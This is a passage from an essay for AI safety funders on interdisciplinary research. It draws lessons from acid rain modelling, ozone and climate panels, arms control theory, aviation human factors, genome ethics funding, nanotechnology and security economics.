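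*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) comes closer to measuring disciplines, because it classifies authors by the fields of their earlier publications. It covers about 102,000 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Among papers by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, 35% had a main question about society, compared with 8% of papers written only by computer scientists. The study defines such questions broadly, to include safety, fairness, healthcare and misinformation.

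They also counted the sentences that express such concerns. Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars wrote 25.7% of those sentences in 2014 but only 3.8% in 2024, while the share written by computer scientists alone rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. A donor therefore shouldn't assume that AI researchers' growing interest in society means they collaborate more with people who study it. The research didn't necessarily get worse, since a computer scientist can learn a good deal about fairness, and counting sentences can't show whether the authors understood the problems they mentioned.

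### Why joint projects fail, and what helps

People from different disciplines often disagree about what counts as proof. A mathematician may want a theorem, an economist a comparison with similar companies, and a lawyer a precedent. *Beyond blind faith* observes that even scholars who borrow from other disciplines apply their own discipline's standards when they review others' borrowing, and often find it careless. Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that such reviewers may also be poor judges of how a project plans to combine disciplines.

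Changing how funders choose reviewers seems to help interdisciplinary proposals. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 proposals to COST, a European programme that funds research networks. COST puts all proposals in one pool, rather than dividing them among panels by discipline, and finds reviewers to match the research areas each proposal names, up to five. The breadth of a proposal had no significant effect on its score. But Australia and COST differ in many other ways, and Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, leaves open whether the method would work for other kinds of grant. A funder of AI safety could test this by sending the same proposals through both systems and comparing the scores.

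Lantsoght (2025), in *Developing interdisciplinary proposals and projects*, advises teams to discuss their terms at the start, because words such as "risk" and "vulnerability" mean different things in different fields. A security engineer uses "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in a program, while a flood planner uses it to mean how badly people would suffer. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar split over "alignment", which safety researchers treat as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat as one of justice. A joint team could therefore agree to improve a model's alignment and then test for two different things.

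Lantsoght's advice takes little effort to follow, but it's only advice. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim show what more careful work on a single term can achieve. EU privacy law requires anonymised data to prevent "singling out" a person, but doesn't define the phrase precisely. According to Feigenbaum and Weitzner, Cohen and Nissim wrote a mathematical definition and tested two common methods of protecting data against it. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, always met the standard. The other method, k-anonymity, makes each person's record look the same as several others. It could fail the standard, although an EU advisory body had previously said that it eliminated the risk of singling out.

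Tenure, a permanent university post, is another obstacle. Feigenbaum and Weitzner warn that the case for it is often harder to make in an interdisciplinary field. Leahey found that interdisciplinary researchers publish fewer papers, which may be one reason if tenure committees count papers. She and a colleague also interviewed 18 humanities scholars who had won a year's fellowship to train in a second discipline, and 78% said that interdisciplinary work took more time. All of them already had tenure, but the delay might hurt a junior researcher's chances of getting it.

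Two arrangements may reduce this penalty. Leahey found that people who kept working with the same collaborators lost less output, so a donor may get more from renewing a good team's grant than from pairing up new strangers. Specialist journals and conferences may also help. In Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy's data, papers on broad topics were not at a disadvantage in journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary. But a paper in such a journal helps a young lawyer get an academic job only if the law school hiring her values it.

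Projects can also fail because the second discipline joins too late. Feigenbaum and Weitzner give the example of American states that require websites to check visitors' ages. Several states had already adopted these checks when the computer scientist Sarah Scheffler explained that they are extremely difficult to do well and threaten everyone's privacy. Australia's law on encrypted messages shows a less obvious version of the problem. Parliament responded to computer scientists' warnings by excusing companies from helping the police if doing so would create a "systemic vulnerability", but lawyers and computer scientists now have to work out how to apply that phrase.

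Both examples concern laws, so they don't show how much a research project would gain from involving other disciplines earlier. Doing so would at least prevent some waste. If a psychologist joins only after engineers have built a tool for supervising AI agents, she can report that people ignore its warnings, but it may be too late to redesign them. A donor could require both disciplines to help write the proposal and give each its own budget. Roytburg and Miller go further, proposing that some conference sessions require papers to have authors from both technical and social sciences. Nobody seems to have tested either rule for AI safety, and researchers might meet a strict requirement by just adding a colleague's name.

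RAND's *Understanding the optimal conditions and approaches for successful interdisciplinary research* describes a three-year study that may provide better answers. Its researchers are following projects from a British scheme for highly interdisciplinary work and observing some of the teams as they work. They chose this approach because there is little evidence on what makes such projects succeed.

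### The case for specialising

People who favour specialisation doubt that each project needs many disciplines, though they can accept that AI safety as a whole does. Greve, commenting on Leahey's study, points out that building on closely related ideas is much easier, and that people tell stories about great interdisciplinary successes but forget everyone who tried and failed. Uzzi's results also give specialists some support, since the most successful papers were firmly based on conventional combinations of earlier work.

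Perhaps the best argument comes from Leahey's own data, in which scientists who drew on many fields did not publish less if the fields were closely related or if they kept distant fields in separate papers. The loss came from combining distant fields in the same paper. An economist who wants to know how much a safety method costs may need only a number from an engineer, and both can return to their own work after one conversation.

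If a joint project produces 9.6% fewer results, each result must be roughly 11% more useful to make up for the loss. The loss may be greater for projects that combine law and machine learning, because most of the scientists Leahey studied worked in science or engineering. A purely technical project, such as making a monitor run faster, would probably gain nothing from a lawyer, so a donor shouldn't ask its team to find one.

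The gain could easily exceed 11% when one discipline's answer can make the other's work useless. A lawyer might draft a law that fails because an AI system's intent is hard to measure, or an engineer might spend two years building a test that no regulator has the power to require. In both cases, a small joint project in the first few weeks would be enough to find the problem, and the specialists could then do most of the remaining work separately.

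## What acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change show

Governments have dealt before with dangers that no single discipline could handle. For acid rain, the thinning ozone layer and climate change, natural scientists had to establish the damage, engineers had to find ways to prevent it, economists had to estimate the cost, and lawyers had to write rules that countries and companies would follow. Acid rain is the closest of the three to an experiment, because the United States and Europe studied it in the same years but organised the work very differently.

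Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from power stations and vehicles, mix with the water in clouds. It acidifies lakes and soils, often far from the source and in another country.

### Ten years of research in the United States

In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which spent about $570 million over a decade. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes its ten task groups, each under a different federal agency. Most worked on the science, but one, Assessments and Policy Analysis, had the job of using the results to compare Congress's options.

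Politicians had a large say in acid rain research, according to *Acid Deposition*, Riordan's account from inside the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By 1982 American and Canadian scientists agreed that sulphur had acidified some lakes, but not on how many, or on what limit would protect the rest. The Canadians proposed a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year, because they had seen no acidic lakes where less than that fell. The Americans objected that some Scandinavian lakes seemed acidic at 10 kilograms. They preferred to estimate the number of acidic lakes at each level from 10 to 40 kilograms.

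New controls on acid rain might have cost $4 billion a year, and their opponents in Congress wanted more research first. Supporters of the controls accepted more research only on gaps in knowledge that mattered to the decision and that the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) could probably narrow within five to ten years. NAPAP's annual budget then grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987.

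NAPAP was studying questions that politicians cared about, but it neglected to assess the answers. The first assessment was due in 1985, but a new director moved the programme towards natural science, and NAPAP disbanded the assessment group and stopped paying for models that combined the science with policy. A worried House subcommittee asked GAO, Congress's auditor, how far NAPAP had assessed its own research. The first assessment came out in 1987, and critics attacked its summary for what it stressed and what it omitted. The next two never appeared, and the final one came too late for the debate on the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

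By its own count, NAPAP had spent less than a tenth of its money on assessment. The official review board found that NAPAP could tell Congress little about, for example, how starting controls sooner or later would affect the economy and lakes. Each side in the debate could quote whichever detailed findings it liked. In *NAPAP*, Russell, who chaired the review board, admires the science but judges that it had practically no influence on the law. He concludes that such programmes must give assessment as high a priority as research.

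But better assessments might not have changed much. Russell also blames political pressure to pass a law rather than fully explain the issues. President Reagan had opposed major new controls, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, proposed his own bill. Pielke and Betsill cite a former official who thought the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish a report that didn't fully support the bill. Economists still influenced the law, though largely outside NAPAP. The law let power stations trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, an idea economists had promoted for decades.

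### How RAINS found the cheapest plan

Europe's negotiators used a computer model called RAINS, which the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) began building in 1983. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, had funders on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Chemists, ecologists and economists worked on the model together, according to *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007). Hordijk and Amann both led the work, so their account may overstate its success.

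Batterman, Amann and colleagues (1986), in *Optimal Sulfur Dioxide Abatement Policies in Europe*, explain the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Forecasts of how much coal, oil and other fuel each of 27 countries will burn give its sulphur emissions.
2. Engineering estimates for methods such as cleaner oil and chimney scrubbers give each country a cost curve, which shows the cheapest way to remove any given amount of sulphur.
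3. A model of the weather gives the share of each country's sulphur that falls on each square of a map of Europe. The squares are 150 kilometres wide.
4. The user limits how much sulphur may fall on each square, and the computer searches for the national cuts that meet every limit at the lowest total cost.

Suppose there are only two countries, X and Y, and one forest to protect. Each country emits 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. The wind carries 10% of X's sulphur to the forest but only 2% of Y's, so 12,000 tonnes fall there each year, but the forest can tolerate only 6,000. Removing a tonne costs 1,000 German marks in X and 500 in Y.

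The cheapest plan makes all the cuts in X, even though each tonne costs less to remove in Y. Keeping one tonne off the forest means removing 10 tonnes in X, for 10,000 marks, or 50 tonnes in Y, for 25,000 marks.

| Plan | X removes | Y removes | Sulphur reaching the forest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 0 | 12,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Equal cuts | 50,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | 6,000 tonnes | 75 million marks |
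| Cheapest plan | 60,000 tonnes | 0 | 6,000 tonnes | 60 million marks |

The cheapest plan saves 15 million marks, but X pays 10 million more than under equal cuts, while Y pays nothing. If Y gave X 15 million marks, both would be better off than under equal cuts, but a computer can't make Y agree to that. In practice, each further cut also costs a country more, because it uses the cheapest methods first, so a real plan would normally spread the cuts more widely.

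Equal percentage cuts can also cost countries very different amounts. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. Batterman and colleagues describe one country that could do this at no cost, because it already planned to rely less on fossil fuels, and another that would have to spend 400 million marks a year.

Before the next agreement, negotiators were set on a 60% cut for every country. They gradually accepted a goal based on critical loads instead, the amount of acid that each ecosystem can tolerate every year without long-term damage. In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare several plans. One would reduce the share of ecosystems above their critical loads from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With small changes, that plan became the basis of the Oslo Protocol of 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving at several billion euros a year compared with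 equal cuts.

### Why the results differed

IIASA quickly answered a question that negotiators had asked. The treaty's secretariat requested the 1986 paper, and IIASA presented it to the countries' experts three years after starting work on RAINS, whereas NAPAP took seven years to publish its first assessment. IIASA also reviewed the input data with each country and had staff from many countries, so its results were hard to dismiss as serving one government's interests.

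It is much less clear that RAINS led to cleaner air. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% since the 1990s, according to Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute. But *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) used data from 1960 to 2002 to compare European countries that had ratified the Helsinki and Oslo agreements with those that had not, and found no significant effect of either agreement. Some governments may have promised only what they expected to do anyway, as the country with the free 30% cut could have done.

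Isaksen (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion about Helsinki and two later agreements, but all three came before Oslo. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that negotiators reached the 1985 Helsinki agreement without any integrated model. Isaksen's result is therefore evidence that treaties can work, but it doesn't show that RAINS worked. The best evidence for RAINS is that it changed the terms of a treaty, whereas NAPAP barely affected a law.

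The two programmes also worked for governments with different aims. European officials had a treaty to renegotiate and wanted numbers. The US government spent most of the 1980s resisting new controls, so it might not have used an American version of RAINS.

### Lawyers and engineers save the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Lawyers played an unusually large part in the response. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and, through it, public health. This meant the EPA had to act on a strong suspicion, even without proof.

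The EPA took little action under Reagan, so the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued it in 1984. To settle the case, the EPA agreed to do more research, join international workshops and support the Vienna Convention, the first ozone treaty. Pielke and Betsill think the lawsuit explains America's return to the negotiations better than the discovery of the ozone hole does, because the group sued six months before anyone published that discovery.

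The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and separate panels have advised its members since 1988. The scientific panel studies the ozone layer. The environmental effects panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and wildlife. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what could replace the harmful chemicals and at what cost. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) brought together a decade of their findings.

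TEAP was the most unusual of these panels because it drew heavily on engineers from industry. Its technical committees originally corresponded to the industries that used CFCs. An atmospheric chemist can measure what a solvent does to ozone, but an engineer at an electronics factory is better placed to test whether the factory could clean its circuit boards with water instead.

Those engineers' employers could gain or lose from the advice, which is one reason to limit what the panel may do. Under the rules published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, TEAP reports on technology and costs but does not recommend policy or judge national plans.

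The panels gave their advice to governments directly and unedited, according to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*. Governments could begin with modest limits and tighten them as the science and the replacements improved. TEAP is still active and published its latest progress report in May 2026.

But ozone was also an easier problem than acid rain. Pielke and Betsill note that only a few large companies produced CFCs and that effective substitutes appeared. C2ES (2015) adds that a few chemical companies initially held the patents on making one group of substitutes, HFCs, so a ban on CFCs created a market for their products. Users also found unpatented alternatives, which kept prices down. The research itself helped produce some of these substitutes, because companies developed some of the HFC processes in response to Molina and Rowland's warning.

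Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is a rough test of how much the substitutes mattered. The same treaty and panels covered it, but some farmers had no replacement that worked as well. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, yet American strawberry growers kept receiving exemptions for about another decade, so good advice evidently couldn't make up for the lack of a good substitute.

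### Three groups on climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research through three working groups. The first covers the physical science, the second covers the effects of warming and how to adapt, and the third covers ways to reduce emissions. Each group writes its own report, followed by a synthesis report that combines them. In the most recent complete round, the three reports appeared between August 2021 and April 2022, and the synthesis appeared in March 2023.

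Critics complain that the disciplines in climate research come together too late. Economists and engineers write scenarios of future emissions, climate scientists run those scenarios through their models, and only then can ecologists study the effects. By then the economists may have moved on to newer scenarios. With RAINS, a computer model of acid rain, a user could change one country's emissions and see the effect on its neighbours' forests within minutes.

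Climate economists have built integrated models too, but they disagree about how to turn warming into money. The best known is William Nordhaus's DICE. Its 2016 version used roughly this formula:

Loss as a percentage of world output = 0.236 × (warming in °C)²

The loss is 2.1% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. Nobody has observed a world economy after 6°C of warming, so the second figure depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Another economist, Martin Weitzman, proposed a curve with about the same loss at 2°C (around 1%) but a loss of half of all output at 6°C.

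Other economists compare how fast countries grow in hot and cool years. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated in 2015 that unchecked warming would leave average incomes 23% lower in 2100 than they would otherwise be. Critics doubt that the effect of one hot year on an economy predicts the effect of a permanently hotter climate.

RAINS avoided this dispute because ecologists estimated the critical loads and economists only had to find the cheapest way to bring pollution closer to them, so nobody had to put a price on damage to forests. Governments can do something similar for the climate by first agreeing on a temperature limit, as they did in Paris in 2015, although they still have to decide how much a lower limit is worth to them.

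### Was social science short of money?

Climate researchers also argue about whether funders neglected the study of how societies change. Overland and Sovacool, in *The misallocation of climate research funding*, searched 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders. They estimate that from 1990 to 2018 the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, and the social sciences and humanities about $4.6 billion. Much of that $4.6 billion went to subjects such as adapting to extreme weather. After checking a random sample of 1,500 social science grants, they concluded that social research on reducing emissions had received 0.12% of all research funding.

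The 0.12% is a share of all research, including medicine and particle physics. Overland and Sovacool put the share of climate research at 5.21%. Their dollar figure, $393 million, matches neither percentage. In their data, 0.12% of all funding would be about $1.6 billion, and 5.21% of climate funding would be about $2.3 billion. The $393 million may be the total for the sample alone. The share is small on any of these figures, but the exact number is uncertain.

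A later study, *Science for whom?* (Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu, 2022), gives a more even picture without correcting the first. It surveyed the leaders of 1,000 publicly funded projects on climate and energy. Social science and economics accounted for 27% of projects, not money, and engineering for 28%. The sample depends on who replied and leans heavily towards Britain and the European Union. The paper repeats the 0.12% figure, but it also cites research by Callaghan and others finding that the IPCC's reports over-represent the social sciences.

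Even a real shortage would not prove that more social science would have cut emissions. Overland and Sovacool, who disclose an interest in social science funding because they are social scientists, admit that much of the existing work is weak. They cite a review of 4,444 energy studies in which 29% had no research design. Engineering and manufacturing may have done more for the climate than any study of behaviour, because the cost of solar panels fell by over 99% between 1975 and 2012. Fossil fuels are also much harder to give up than CFCs, because nearly every industry and household depends on them.

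### An IPCC for AI

In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed the expert panel that later produced the *International AI Safety Report*, citing the IPCC as an inspiration. Like the IPCC, the AI panel reviews existing research for governments without recommending policies. Its report covers the whole subject in one volume, so readers don't have to wait a year for a synthesis of three volumes, as they do with the IPCC.

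The IPCC's summaries and the AI report differ most in what governments have to agree to. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions hard for them to disown later. The AI report doesn't need governments to approve its text and can come out every year, but no government has committed itself to what it says.

Even a yearly report is slow for AI, since parts of the 2026 edition were out of date by July. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, and a panel cannot review test results that a company keeps private.

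## What nuclear weapons, aviation, genetics, nanotechnology and computer security show

America's acid rain programme produced good science that barely affected the law. In five other fields, economists, psychologists, lawyers and sociologists joined physicists, engineers and biologists to study a new technology. Their influence varied. Some redesigned the equipment, while others wrote reports that few people with power had to read.

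### Why fewer missiles can be more dangerous

In the summer of 1960, a study group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to work out what arms control was for. It included the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, the economist Thomas Schelling, the political scientist Morton Halperin and the lawyer Louis Sohn, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met at the Pugwash conferences since 1957, but the Cambridge group had more people who studied bargaining and strategy. That autumn, Schelling and Halperin tested chapters of their book *Strategy and Arms Control* in a joint Harvard–MIT seminar. The Ford Foundation helped pay for the work, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*.

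Their main idea was that the risk of war depends on how much a country gains from a surprise attack, and not only on the number of weapons. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles at sites the other can see, and each missile has a 90% chance of destroying one of the enemy's on the ground. A country that fires all 100 first leaves its enemy with about 10. A treaty that cut both sides to 10 missiles could make war more likely, because a first strike would then leave the victim with only one. Building missile submarines that nobody can find could make war less likely, because striking first would then achieve almost nothing.

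Missiles that can survive an attack also make accidents less dangerous. Without them, Halperin explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), if one of country B's missiles hit country A by mistake, A might know it was an accident and still have to attack. B would expect A to retaliate and might strike first to prevent it, so A could not safely wait. If both sides know that their forces can "ride out" an attack, they have time to talk. Halperin thought that having such forces on both sides was probably safer than total disarmament.

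Several members of the seminar, including McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow, soon joined the Kennedy administration, which gave the theorists an unusually direct route to power. Schelling had seen the value of a direct communications link between the White House and the Kremlin, and the two governments set one up in 1963. The theory's influence on the treaties that followed is less clear. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for stability can't fully explain the negotiations, because both superpowers also used arms control to protect their dominance over other countries. Governments may have listened to the theorists partly because the advice suited them.

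### When the main donor leaves

For about forty years the MacArthur Foundation was one of the largest funders of work on nuclear risk. From 2015 it concentrated its money on a few time-limited "big bets", including one on nuclear risk. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation decided to wind down the nuclear bet after a midpoint review. The foundation announced the decision in February 2021 and made its last nuclear grants in 2023.

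The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear security field fairly carefully, spending more than $30 million on closing grants, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. But Russia invaded Ukraine while those grants were running, and the foundation's evaluation says the programme ended "at a sensitive moment". Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* later found that nuclear security was in the most trouble of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

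Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a funding gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors such as Longview Philanthropy. That is less than 3% of what Longview moved towards AI risk in the first half of 2026. A field can evidently last for decades and have former members in the White House, yet still depend on one foundation's board.

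### Errors that pilots did not cause

The US Army Air Forces rushed the B-17 bomber into service in 1941 and then blamed pilot error for a series of accidents, some of them fatal. UX Magazine's *Pilot Error, Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come* describes how it assigned a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, to investigate. After landing, some pilots had raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps, which dropped the aircraft on its belly. The two controls looked alike and sat close together. The remedy was to give them different shapes, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

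In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones showed that the problem went well beyond one aircraft. They used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors in operating controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). A companion report from the Aero Medical Laboratory, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analysed 270 errors in reading instruments. Fitts and Jones concluded that much "pilot error" came from designers' wrong assumptions about how pilots worked. A pilot who pulls the wrong lever may need more training, but when many competent pilots make the same mistake, it is cheaper and safer to change the lever.

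The reports could not show how often pilots made each mistake, because nobody had counted the times they used the controls correctly, and pilots who died could not describe their errors. But an engineer choosing the shape of a handle doesn't need an exact rate, and can soon find out whether pilots still confuse the handle with another one.

The psychologists also worked inside the command that developed and bought aircraft, so they didn't have to persuade an outside company to read their papers. The armed forces had commissioned several dozen leading psychologists during the war, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. In July 1945 Fitts and Walter Grether arrived at Wright Field in Ohio to set up a psychology branch in the Aero Medical Laboratory, which belonged to that command. The branch grew into the Air Force's Human Engineering Division, and its successor still operates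 at the same base.

An AI company could copy the method cheaply. It could collect several hundred accounts of people approving agent actions they should have stopped, and look for mistakes that many competent people make in the same place. It would probably need new error categories, because supervising an agent consists mostly of reading. When researchers tried Fitts and Jones's system on cars and computers forty years later, the categories for reading errors transferred less well than those for control errors, according to *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989).

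### Five per cent for ethics

In October 1988 James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. The whole project was expected to cost about $3 billion. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, report that the NIH's genome centre first set aside 3% and soon raised this to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed it to. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year the two agencies had spent a total of about $76 million on this research.

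The money produced thousands of articles and books and a new academic field. Dolan and colleagues also credit the research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people. For example, an employer can't refuse to hire a healthy woman because a test shows that she is likely to develop breast cancer. The research also informed a government report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that limited patents on human genes. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, so this account may overstate the research's influence, and nobody can tell whether Congress would have passed the same law without the research.

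Critics thought the programme had too little influence on decisions. A working group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists was supposed to develop policy as well as guide the research, but its budget came from the genome project. In 1996 its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews also reported hearing Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Watson may have been joking, but the group could not make the genome project do anything.

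Later that year, a review by the Joint NIH/DOE Committee concluded that the working group's job was too broad and that the group sat in the wrong part of government. Agencies whose mission was to map genes were badly placed to write rules on health insurance or employment. The committee proposed moving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary, but leaving the research grants inside the genome project, where ethicists could keep up with the science. The remaining members of the working group resigned.

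A fixed share of the budget gives researchers money but no say in decisions. If Anthropic had set aside 5% of what it is estimated to have spent on computing for its own use in the first half of 2026, the recipients would have had about $300 million. That is roughly four times what the genome programme spent in its first decade, before adjusting for inflation, but it would not have let them delay a model. Dolan and colleagues want funders to decide who is responsible for turning the research into something policymakers can use, though they don't think every scholar should have to change policy.

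### Social science before the products

Nanotechnology uses materials and devices built from parts a few billionths of a metre across. According to Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues in *An assessment of engaged social science research*, Congress committed early to studying nanotechnology's social effects, hoping to make the research more responsive to public values and concerns. From 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two centres for this work, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona centre wanted social scientists to work with laboratory researchers and members of the public while the technology was still developing. This is sensible in principle, because changing an experiment costs much less than recalling a product.

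Evaluators have studied whether the funding created a network of researchers who cite one another. That is a fair test of field-building, but a network can thrive without any company or agency using its work. According to UCSB's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*, the Santa Barbara centre published its main synthesis reports, including policy recommendations, as its 11 years of funding ended. By then its staff had little time to persuade anyone to adopt the recommendations.

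In July 2024 the federal office that coordinates nanotechnology research held a workshop on social science. Its summary, *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024), still identified room to expand work beyond environmental, health and safety research, which already had its own federal working group. Safety research was probably better established because toxicologists can answer questions that regulators have to settle, such as whether workers may breathe a certain dust, while no official was waiting for most of the answers that social scientists could give.

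### Why British cash machines were easy to rob

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Ross Anderson noticed that American banks spent less on security than British banks but suffered less card fraud. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that he could not explain this until he had dinner with the economist Hal Varian in May 2000. If an American customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks could push the losses onto customers and became careless.

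Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) turned this into a general rule that a system is likely to fail when the people who could protect it don't suffer the loss. For instance, someone might pay $100 to protect their own computer from viruses, but not even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon.

Anderson also explained why engineers can't solve the problem just by testing more. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of them, so the defender will probably have missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is ten times too high on his own assumptions. The correct figures make his argument stronger.)

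AI now does much of this testing, and at first that may help the attacker more. If both sides had 100 times as many hours of testing, the defender would find about 63% of the bugs in a year. The attacker would find about 100 bugs, including about 37 that the defender had missed. The defender would catch up after several years, but only if the program gained no new bugs. So it matters a great deal whether the company selling the program has a reason to make it safe from the start.

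About 17 people heard Anderson's talk in December 2001. The following June, he and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security in Berkeley, inviting people who had written scattered earlier articles on the subject. Attendance doubled the next year, and the 25th workshop took place in June 2026. Starting the field took an engineer with a puzzle, an economist who recognised it and a year's sabbatical, and it cost almost nothing compared with the $68 million that the Olin Foundation spent on law and economics.

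### Did changing the incentives work?

Security economists recommended requiring companies to tell customers when hackers steal their data, hoping that embarrassment would make companies more careful. The evidence that this works is mixed. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) cites a study finding that such laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. A later study by Aniket Kesari, summarised in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, found that telling customers had little effect by itself, but that requiring companies to tell state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%.

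Customers may not punish careless companies. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 of its shops that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers were angry, the first group should have lost more business, but the study found no sign of this. Its estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 15%. The estimate for visits is more convincing, since it is consistent with a fall of at most about 5%.

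Britain has since tried a more direct version of Anderson's remedy. In an authorised payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending them money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most victims up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the total amount stolen through these scams was 21% lower after the change than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The largest falls were at the banks that previously had the most fraud. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration.

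This is encouraging but not conclusive. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and some criminals may have switched to payments it doesn't cover. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that losses *rose* by 19% in 2025, according to LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, so its 2025 figure includes many older scams. But older scams become a less convincing explanation as time passes, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026.

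Banks now want technology and telecoms companies to do more, because scammers find many of their victims through those companies' services. Anderson's rule gives them some support, since a social network can remove a fake advertisement but doesn't repay the victim. In the United States, by contrast, Pape (2026) reports in *GOP fraud plan* that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee declined in July to make banks bear the losses from such scams. Anderson had praised the country's rules on cash machines, which applied the same principle to an older kind of fraud.

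### Comparing the five

The entries in this table are judgements, and a historian of any one field might dispute them.

| Field | Who framed the question | Did the newcomers have power over decisions? | How fast was feedback? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Physicists, economists and other strategists together | Some, once several joined the government | Very slow, since nobody could test the theory in a war | Ideas about which weapons are dangerous; the effect on treaties is disputed |
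| Aviation | The air force, then its psychologists | Yes, from inside the organisation that bought the aircraft | Fast, from frequent accidents and flights | Controls and instruments |
| Genetics | The genome project's leaders | Little; they could advise but not decide | Slow, over years | Some influence on laws and research rules |
| Nanotechnology | Congress and the National Science Foundation | Little | Slow, with few finished products to study | A new research community; little clear effect on decisions |
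| Computer security | An engineer and an economist together | None at first, more once regulators took up their ideas | Fairly fast, from fraud figures | Rules on disclosure, and a new way of explaining security failures |

The psychologists at Wright Field had nearly every advantage, because the air force wanted an answer, could act on it, and could soon see whether it worked. The ethicists and social scientists in genetics and nanotechnology had steady funding but lacked most of those advantages, and they seem to have had less effect. Computer security is the best evidence that newcomers can start without power if they explain a failure that people in the field already want to understand.

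Five cases can't prove this pattern. Like Muehlhauser's histories of new fields, they leave out the attempts that nobody wrote about. Power and fast feedback also tended to go together, so the table can't show which mattered more. And in aviation the government was the customer, whereas private companies own the frontier models.

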